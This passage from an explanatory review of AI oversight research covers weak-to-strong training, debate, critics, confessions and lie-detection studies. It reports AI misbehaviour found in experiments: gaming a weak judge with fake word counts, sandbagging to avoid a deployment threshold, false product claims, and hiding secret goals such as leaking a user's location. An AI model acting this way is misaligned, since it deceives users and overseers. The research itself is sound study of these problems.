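| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% |

The student did better than its teacher in nearly every setting, so training on poor labels can draw out knowledge that the labeller lacks. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task most closely tied to how developers train assistants.

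Burns and colleagues improved on these figures, though no method worked on every task. In chess, using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped. On the language questions, they added a second term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

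The second term is a problem for anyone who wants honest probabilities. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it as comparing the student's probability with that same probability rounded to 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 50%, the term pushes a student that is 60% sure of a fault towards 100%. The student may then give more correct answers but become worse at expressing doubt.

#### How much the students copied

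Counting how often a student agrees with its teacher can show whether the student copied the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with the teacher on 70. If the student agrees on 85, it must have repeated at least 15 of the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and teacher was consistently high and often clearly above the teacher's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy tended to rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. The student seems to have learned the intended task first and the teacher's mistakes later.

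Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language questions. But the researchers had to find that moment by checking the student against correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The confidence term reduced the copying, mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong.

Developers could try to keep mistakes out of the data by using only questions that labellers find easy. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on easy questions with correct labels. On the hardest chess puzzles, models trained on easy puzzles did no better than models with no such training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language questions, models trained on the 30% or 50% that GPT-4 rated easiest generalised very well, though the ratings were rough. Easy questions are therefore a promising source of labels for some subjects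 and a poor one for others, and developers may not find out which subjects are which until someone checks the model's answers to hard questions.

#### Predictable and random mistakes

Two teachers with the same accuracy can affect a student very differently. Random errors, such as a tester's wrong clicks, usually leave the right answer as the most likely label. But if a teacher fails every faulty program except those whose fault involves dates, a student that can recognise date handling fits the labels best by passing those programs too.

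Burns and colleagues tested this difference. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity, giving the student all the features its teacher used and more. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. They then trained a student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's error rate. This student was much more accurate than its labels.

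A further test used several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places, such as on the longest questions. The results varied greatly. When the errors followed a simple rule, such as question length, the student learned them quickly. With random errors, its accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme version, each question ended with the teacher's verdict, in a line such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", so the student could match the teacher's labels by repeating that opinion. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it averaged about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original questions. Training on labels that always agree with the opinion in the prompt would also teach a model to flatter.

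A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) helps to explain these results. It applies to squared errors, and assumes among other things that the student is able to represent the truth:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − student's disagreement with the teacher's labels.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the labels by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The guaranteed improvement equals the student's remaining disagreement with the labels. If the student can fit every mistake in the labels, that disagreement is zero and no improvement is guaranteed.

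*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reaches similar conclusions for classification. The teacher's accuracy and calibration both limit the student's, and too much training leads the student to fit the teacher's errors. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities therefore can't rely on a larger student to make up for a badly calibrated teacher.

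The evidence suggests that models copy predictable mistakes much more readily than random ones. Most of it comes from experiments in which small models stand in for people, which may make copying look less common than it would be with human labellers. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but they warn that a language model has probably had little reason to learn how a smaller model goes wrong. Pretraining does give it a great deal of practice at predicting people. If a labeller skims programs and passes any that look tidy, a capable model could learn that rule from his labels.

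## Predicting the conclusions of better-informed people

If a capable model can learn the skimmer's rule from his labels, it can also learn from a better labeller. A developer might therefore accept that the model will predict its labeller, and work on improving the labeller. Predicting the tester's verdict would help the hotel's owner much more than predicting the skimmer's, and nobody would have to find out what the model believes.

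### Reasons to keep people as the target

Predictions of human conclusions are easy to check. Ouyang and colleagues had no way to measure InstructGPT's honesty, but they could measure how well a reward model predicted their labellers' choices. A developer can also check predictions about questions that no test will settle. If a model predicts that most engineers on a panel would call an unbuilt design safe, the developer can show the panel the design and count the votes.

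Researchers can also study how people go wrong by giving evaluators more time, hiding some of the evidence or revealing the result, and seeing how the verdicts change. If reviewers miss faults involving dates, the firm can train them to look for these. A model's beliefs are harder to correct this way while researchers still disagree about how to find them.

On some questions, human judgment may be the answer the user wants. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about what people prefer. Suppose the hotel's owner asks whether a letter of apology to overcharged guests sounds sincere. A model can't have evidence that the letter sounds sincere in a way no thoughtful reader would ever recognise. The best answer is plausibly what such readers would say, so an honest model would give the same answer as one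 that predicted them.

This argument covers fewer questions than it might seem to, because a question about values can also depend on facts. Whether the hotel should refund its guests is a question of fairness, but the answer depends on how many of them the program overcharged. People's values also change, and Jain and colleagues doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. A developer would therefore need to keep collecting judgments, preferably from people who knew the relevant facts.

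### Rating advice after the result is known

A labeller who rates advice as soon as she receives it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried showing the labeller a simulated result before she gave her rating. Their main experiment used a shopping chatbot that helped customers choose between three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but customers had to ask about them.

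During training, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and gave a preference between two chatbot services. In ordinary training it gave this preference straight after the conversation, while in the hindsight version it was first shown whether the product it had bought met its requirements. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

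They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each version. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers also scored each decision, giving −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

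| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the other correctly said that none did. The first chatbot had been given the right answer, so its false claim probably wasn't due to ignorance. This is better evidence about honesty than Wen and colleagues' study, where the models may not have known that their answers were wrong.

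The simulated results don't have to be perfect for the method to work. Liang and colleagues point out that these results can be independent of what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the labeller learns only what the simulation includes. If a television is likely to break in its third year and the simulation ends on the day of purchase, hindsight training won't discourage the chatbot from recommending it.

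Waiting for real results avoids this problem. *Future-as-Label* (2026) points out that waiting also provides new evidence, which a judge who only rereads the original question doesn't have.

### Giving labellers tools and evidence

The obvious way to check code is to run tests that the model hasn't seen, so that it can't tailor its program to pass them. Factual claims rarely have such a test, so the labeller has to look for evidence. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how an AI assistant could help labellers find it. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, and had careful raters establish which were accurate.

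An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the assistant's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

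The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the assistant's work on the 280 hard sentences. Seeing its search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did even better if the assistant was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people if it was wrong. Overall, the extra material brought no clear benefit. If a labeller simply adopts the assistant's verdict, her labels add no information beyond it, and a model trained on them would learn to predict the assistant.

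The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence. But the benefit was gone when the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters. Practice had raised the average unassisted person's accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped with the hard sentences, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers would have to keep testing whether a tool still helps.

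AI labellers can use tools too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that fact-checking tools helped AI labellers compare long factual answers, and that with the tools they agreed with the reference labels more often than human labellers did. But GPT-4o's score without the tools ranged from 63% to 78% depending on how the researchers worded the prompt and read off the answer, so some errors that seem to come from a labeller's ignorance may come from a badly worded question.

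### Criticism written by models

A model can also point out flaws for the labeller to check. This works if checking a flaw is easier than finding it. Few reviewers would think to test the hotel program with a stay over New Year, but anyone can run that test once a model suggests it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people noticed more flaws in answers when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested a model called CriticGPT on code to which people had deliberately added bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people alone, and raised fewer trivial or imaginary problems than the model alone.

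*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when criticism helps an AI judge evaluate a stronger model. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions after hearing only from the model that wrote them.

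The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Their score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Criticism raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards a mistake.

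Where criticism failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs, but it makes sense, since a critic can improve the labels only if it tells the judge something new and the judge uses it. One round of criticism provided most of the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable.

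A long or technical criticism may be as hard to judge as the original answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests having someone criticise the criticism, then criticise that too. Each step may move the labeller's attention from details to broader principles, and people are often better at comparing two things than at judging one alone.

### Debate between models

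In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that each model will expose the other's misleading arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. The study involved 507 people over five experiments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

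About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic experiment, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a separate experiment, people questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a small change that could be due to chance.

Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but more than four in ten judges were still wrong on a question with two possible answers. When several judges' votes were combined, with more weight for the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting groups of people discuss the debate made almost no difference.

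Debate was less reliable when the judges were AI models. With no beliefs imposed on the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. An AI labeller may therefore be a poor substitute for a human judge in a debate, even if it starts out better informed.

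Other comparisons of debate with simpler kinds of help have also given mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat a single adviser for all five types of judge tested. But in a study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw two write-ups of the same evidence arguing for opposite verdicts did no better than without help, and significantly worse than people who saw only the evidence.

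#### Training models to debate

These experiments show how reading a debate affects a judge, but not whether the judge's verdicts would be a good reward over thousands of training steps, during which a model can learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

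In ordinary training, the model's reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its solution. In debate training, the same model also acted as a critic, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

Under ordinary training, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and the model earned more reward even as it solved fewer problems. Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. The small gain in peak accuracy probably matters less than the stability, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

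The result depended on limiting the length of the criticisms. When the researchers set no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training would probably lead the critic to exploit the judge.

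Carro and colleagues used human judges but didn't train the debaters to win. Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters but used an AI judge. It would be useful to know whether people remain reliable judges when models have had long practice at persuading them.

### Predicting a labeller who doesn't exist

Developers can't give every labeller unlimited time and help. They could instead collect what evidence they can about how people's conclusions improve, then have a model predict what someone would conclude in better conditions.

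#### After long thought

Owain Evans and co-authors explored one version of this in 2018. They proposed training a model to predict what people would conclude after taking their time, using many quick judgments and only a few careful ones, because careful ones are harder to collect. Developers could check some of these predictions by having people think the questions through.

An extra hour might help a hurried reviewer who can see the date routine, but it will help less if the routine is missing. In that case, a model that accurately predicts his conclusion will still leave out anything it knows that he couldn't have inferred. Predictions of what he would conclude after a year of thought would also be hard to check, because no one would supply the labels.

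#### With better background assumptions

Christiano and colleagues discuss a more speculative method called imitative generalization. It searches for changes to people's picture of the world that would help them to make better predictions, then asks people to answer questions with those changes in mind. In a simple version, the changes are written notes, each with a score:

score of a note = log(how plausible people find it) + log(probability of the known results according to people who accept it).

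Suppose the tester has run ten programs like the hotel's and found faults in eight. Reviewers with no notes give each program a 20% chance of a fault. Reviewers who accept a note saying that this firm's date routines usually return the day of the year give each program an 80% chance. The ten results are 4,096 times as probable under the second estimate as under the first. The note is therefore more probable than the reviewers' original assumptions, unless they considered it more than 4,096 times less plausible before seeing the results.

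Another note might claim that a program is faulty if the third letter of its name is a vowel. If this fit all ten results perfectly, it would make them 149 times as probable as the note about date routines does. But people would surely find it more than 149 times less plausible, so it would still lose. Their sense of plausibility protects them from notes that fit the known results by accident.

Nobody could read millions of notes, so a model has to learn how people would answer if they accepted each note. Reviewers could then use the winning note to label programs the tester hasn't run. Their labels would still be human conclusions, but would draw on patterns no reviewer had noticed.

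#### With an ideal evaluator

Another approach is to tell the model during training what kind of evaluator produced each label, then ask it to answer for a better one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two small experiments. Each training example described its evaluator. After training, the researchers gave the model a description of an evaluator who had none of the earlier evaluators' faults.

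The first experiment concerned political bias. The researchers generated 3,240 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from opposite sides. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers written from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with no neutral answers. One version of the model also saw a correct description of the viewpoint behind each answer. Another saw the same descriptions randomly shuffled, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

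The researchers then asked for unbiased answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts, and another model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally fair. With correct descriptions, the answers were equally fair in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% with no descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The model also refused less often.

In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether it was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model was given a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. When s was above 1, the model earned more by agreeing with a wrong answer than by rejecting it. After training, the researchers gave the model a description of an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

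| Training | Even-handed on politics | Wrongly agreed on addition | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions cut wrongful agreement by more than half on average across nine training runs. The model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator in six of the runs but kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

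The original model did better on politics than any of the trained versions. Harris and colleagues reply that it had not been trained on the biased data, and that they wanted to know how much fairness a model could keep after such training. That aim is reasonable, since a developer may have no unbiased labels. But the original model could evidently already write even-handed answers, so the description may only have helped preserve this ability. The judging may also have favoured the method, because closely related Claude models wrote the training answers and graded the results.

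The addition experiment required less extrapolation than the description of an ideal evaluator suggests. Whenever s was below 1, the model already earned more for correcting the user than for agreeing. If the values of s were evenly spread, this was true of half the evaluators in training, so the model only had to extend a pattern that had already been rewarded. One-digit sums are also easy for anyone to check. Neither experiment tested whether a model would report something that every evaluator in its training had missed.

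In principle, the method could make predicting an evaluator's conclusion give the same answer as reporting the model's own belief. If the model predicts the verdict of an evaluator who knows for certain whether the hotel program has a fault, its best prediction is its own belief, for the same reason that the tester's labels reward honesty. But the model might instead treat the ideal evaluator as an excellent human reviewer and predict the mistakes that even such a reviewer would make. The developer would need a way to tell which evaluator the model was predicting.

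### When the labeller can't catch up

All these methods try to give the labeller knowledge that the model already has. To reward honest answers on every question, they would have to give her everything relevant that the model knows. Christiano called this problem informed oversight. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* describes how a model could know that its answer has a flaw but be unable to explain the flaw to a person, in which case its criticism won't help.

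Christiano and colleagues considered how much improving the labels could help in the vault example, where a human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person. They started with a realistic improvement, then made steadily more optimistic assumptions about what developers could do.

#### Asking the person who planned the theft

A trusted person could operate the vault's machinery, try to fool people watching the camera, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that someone could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion will get this case wrong, so training on the operator's labels will penalise it.

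But the operator and the observer understand the world the same way, and the observer would have followed the plan if someone had explained it. A reporter could therefore fit the labels by simulating an extremely thorough person who checks for as many of the hundred weaknesses as possible. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a physical effect in the computer's memory that no person understands.

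#### Letting AI systems teach people

Developers could use AI assistants to do research and explain the results, so that people would understand such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these assistants would be honest. Debate is one proposed method for training them.

The difficulty is that teaching people everything the vault's AI knows might take much more computation than training the AI did. Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not a person could learn the result. For example, a model might learn to predict how proteins fold with far less computation than another model would need to learn to explain why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would add only a little computation, because developers might not use one that added more.

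#### Finding the best picture of the world

Imitative generalization might avoid this problem because it doesn't require people to discover the best assumptions through ordinary research. But those assumptions might not be about diamonds or thieves. Someone who adopted them could predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

People might be able to study such a picture of the world and recognise which parts of it correspond to ordinary objects. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules might take us tens of thousands of years, but if we already had the program, matching them to everyday things could take only a few. They couldn't say how people would know they had found the right match, though, and concluded that better labels would have to be combined with some other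 pressure towards honest translation.

#### What partial help achieves

This worst-case argument shows that the labeller might still lack some of the model's knowledge, but not that the labeller will lack most of it. Each of the three strategies lets people label more situations correctly, and in those situations a model that predicts the labeller's answer also reports the truth. A reviewer who learns to test dates over New Year still misses other faults, but the hotel's owner gets the right answer about those dates.

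How much this protects the owner of the diamond depends on how the system chooses its plans. Suppose that 1% of possible plans would fool the labellers, and that these always look slightly better than the rest. A system that picked a plan at random would fool the labellers 1% of the time, but one that compared 500 random plans and chose the one that looked best would fool them more than 99% of the time.

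Suppose tools and critics help the labellers until only one plan in 10,000 would fool them. The system that compares 500 plans would then fool them only about 5% of the time, but a system that compared 50,000 would be back above 99%. Better labellers can make a system much safer at its current strength, but to keep it that safe, they need to keep improving as its search becomes more powerful.

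## Training methods aimed at honest reports

Developers can also try to reward honesty itself. This is easier for some reports than for others. If a model cheats on a programming task, the evidence is in its code, so a judge who couldn't have solved the task can still confirm the cheating once the model points to the right lines. Other reports are much harder to check, because doing so seems to require knowing what the model believes, and nobody has a reliable way to find that out.

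### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, when a message asks for one after the main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for the admission.

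Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method at OpenAI, explain why it might succeed even with a judge that is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a task's tests with a proper solution and a 50% chance of passing them with a trick. It does best to use the trick. In its confession, it can then either deny the trick or show the judge how it worked. Honesty earns more if

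probability that the judge accepts the admission > probability that the judge accepts the denial.

If the judge accepts half of all false denials but 90% of admissions, the model does best by confessing. The judge only has to check evidence that the model supplies, so it doesn't need the right answer to the task or any information that the model lacks.

OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failures in the main answers, but by the end the model was admitting nearly all of its failures in the confessions.

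In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

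It is less clear how much of this honesty came from the training. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said outright that it had failed to meet an objective, instead of saying it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. This is useful to a developer, but it could mean that the model had become more thorough rather than less inclined to lie.

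Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, giving it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases. The motive is harder for a judge to check than the wrong answers.

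A confession may also leave out problems that its format doesn't cover. For this reason, Barak and colleagues see confessions as a supplement to reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced a model, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read this reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning.

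In December 2025 OpenAI described the method as a proof of concept that it hadn't yet trained at large scale. Because the judge doesn't need the right answers, Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tasks, instead of only special safety exercises.

### Admitting planted errors

Researchers don't need a judge if they plant the errors themselves. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions for *Spilling the Beans*, each with a right and a wrong answer. The model gives the right answer in half of their 770 training examples and the wrong one in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both replies, so it learned to give false answers to some questions and then to admit it. They call this self-report fine-tuning.

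The researchers tested the model on much longer tasks with a secret objective. In one, a user asked it to book flights for visitors to a conference, but its developer had instructed it to book only American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive, and to keep this confidential. In other tasks the secret objective was to share the user's location with an outside address, obtain the user's email address or send a suspicious link. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

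They measured detection with the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if the questioning catches nearly all the hidden objectives and raises few false alarms. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. Follow-up questions drew 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. When the researchers also gave the trained model an innocent cover story, it revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks. The trained model still pursued the secret objectives, but it no longer hid them when asked.

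#### Something to correct

Training on the false answers was essential. Li and colleagues trained another version only on the admissions, with the false answers already in the conversation. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. This is probably because the training had almost nothing to correct, since GPT-4.1 could already say whether such answers were true 99% of the time. Training it only to give false answers lowered this to 72% (guessing would give 50%). The full method therefore seems to create a tendency to lie and then train the model out of it, and what the model learns carries over to other lies.

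A second experiment bears directly on whether honesty training should follow the facts or the model's belief. The researchers collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 had answered wrongly ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They took this as a sign that it believed the wrong answer. They then trained the model on two sets of admissions that contradicted each other:

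| Training data | Correct answer | The model's usual wrong answer | Effect on hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the facts | Model must call it true | Model must call it false | Honesty mostly disappeared |
| Follows the model's belief | Model must call it false | Model must call it true | Honesty largely returned, but not fully |

A model trained to affirm falsehoods it believed became more open about its secret objectives than one trained to affirm truths it didn't believe. The experiment used only one model, and the researchers inferred its beliefs from its repeated answers. But the result suggests that marking a sincere mistake as a lie teaches the model something other than honesty. To train honest reports, a developer therefore has to know what the model believes as well as what is true, at least on the training questions.

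After the training, GPT-4.1 followed a developer's instruction over a user's conflicting one 61% of the time, down from 72%. The model had been told to keep its secret objectives confidential, so it may have revealed them partly because it had become less obedient. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. The model could also read the objectives in its prompt, whereas a model that had acquired a goal through training might be unable to put it into words.

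Developers who don't want to train a working model to give false answers can train a copy and question it about the original's work. This was less effective than training the working model itself, especially for drawing out details or when the model had a cover story, but it still worked far better than questioning the untrained original.

### Models with known secrets

Developers most need honest answers on tasks for which they have no labels. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways to get them. Working at Anthropic, they assembled five settings in which a Claude model makes false statements, and didn't allow any method to use labels from those settings. The researchers themselves had evidence of what each model knew:

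| Setting | False answers | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Wrong multiple-choice answers when the user seems to intend harm | It answers correctly when the user shows no such intent |
| Missing password | Wrong answers to mathematics problems | It usually answers correctly when the prompt contains a password |
| Coded instruction | Denials that it has a secret instruction | It follows the instruction, which arrives in a simple cipher |
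| Hidden goal | Denials that it exploits biases in reward models | Other prompts can get it to describe the goal, though this evidence is weaker |
| Assigned role | False statements that suit the role | It answers correctly outside the role |

The best training method used around 10,000 developer instructions that push Claude to deceive. In one, Claude is a car technician who must play down dangerous faults. A user then asks whether the model has any deceptive instructions, or whether its last advice was honest, and the training answer is truthful. Claude wrote these answers when the researchers instructed it to be honest, so nobody had to judge each one.

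This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Also prompting the models to be completely honest raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, had a clearly smaller effect, so forgetting how to lie doesn't fully explain the improvement. The training contained nothing about the test settings, so the improvement must have come from knowledge the models already had.

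Results varied widely between tests. With training and prompting together, the models were honest around 80% of the time or more on the harmful requests, coded instructions and assigned roles. Without the password, the best method recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocked. The hidden goal was hardest, with an honesty rate of 36% after training and 10% with prompting alone.

Like Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained on situations in which the model would otherwise have deceived the user. The two studies make it likely that training on examples where the model would have been honest anyway isn't enough to teach honesty. A model that already says elephants are bigger than mice learns nothing about honesty by practising that answer. This may also explain why confession training changed so little in some respects, since OpenAI used ordinary tasks where the model may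 have had no inclination to lie in its confession.

#### A separate voice for honesty

Confessions depend on a model treating the second output differently from the first. Wang and colleagues tried to create the same separation by marking some replies as honest-only and applying honesty training only to those replies. In some versions, they gave these replies a very different style or trained the ordinary assistant to lie when asked the same questions.

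None of these versions did better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest. The models still sometimes lied in their honest-only replies, and honesty training in those replies also made the ordinary assistant more honest. The researchers nevertheless consider the idea promising. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes separating the two more strictly by putting the honest character in extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its normal work. Training the honest character then can't affect the main answers, whereas confession training and self-report fine-tuning change the weights that produce those answers.

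#### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Wang and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to judge whether a quoted answer of its own contained a falsehood. Without extra training, the models' suspicion scores ranked a false answer above a true one 82% of the time on average. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 88%. Even models trained to lie usually recognised the lie when it was quoted to them, so they hadn't learned to defend it in every context.

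Developers can also use a lie detector to decide which answers need closer review during preference training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found that this left less undetected deception in larger models, but produced too many false alarms when the detector's training data didn't resemble the new task.

### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

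Planted errors and known secrets aren't available for most questions. Peer prediction, a method from economics for collecting honest answers from crowds, rewards each report according to how well it helps someone predict another person's report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several participants answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has read earns

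log(probability of the other answer after reading) − log(probability before reading).

Suppose the expert thinks it 50% likely that a second model will report a fault in the hotel program. After reading the first model's report, which explains why the date routine looks suspicious, the expert raises its estimate to 80%. If the second model does report a fault, the first receives a reward of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. An evasive report that left the expert at 50% would have received 0, and a misleading one that moved it to 20% would have received −0.92. A proper scoring rule determines the expert's own reward.

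The expert doesn't need to know whether the program has a fault. It has to know how the participants' answers tend to go together.

#### Why the common answer needn't win

Qiu and colleagues give an example in which this need not reward the most common answer. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it returns to where it began. How many times does it turn? Most people answer 3, because one circumference is three times the other. The correct answer is 4, because travelling around the larger circle adds an extra turn. The question appeared on an American college admissions test in 1982, and the people who set it also got it wrong.

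Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can often see why others will answer 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to answer 4. In general, a well-informed person can predict a badly informed person's answer better than the reverse, so an informative report can earn a higher reward than a popular one.

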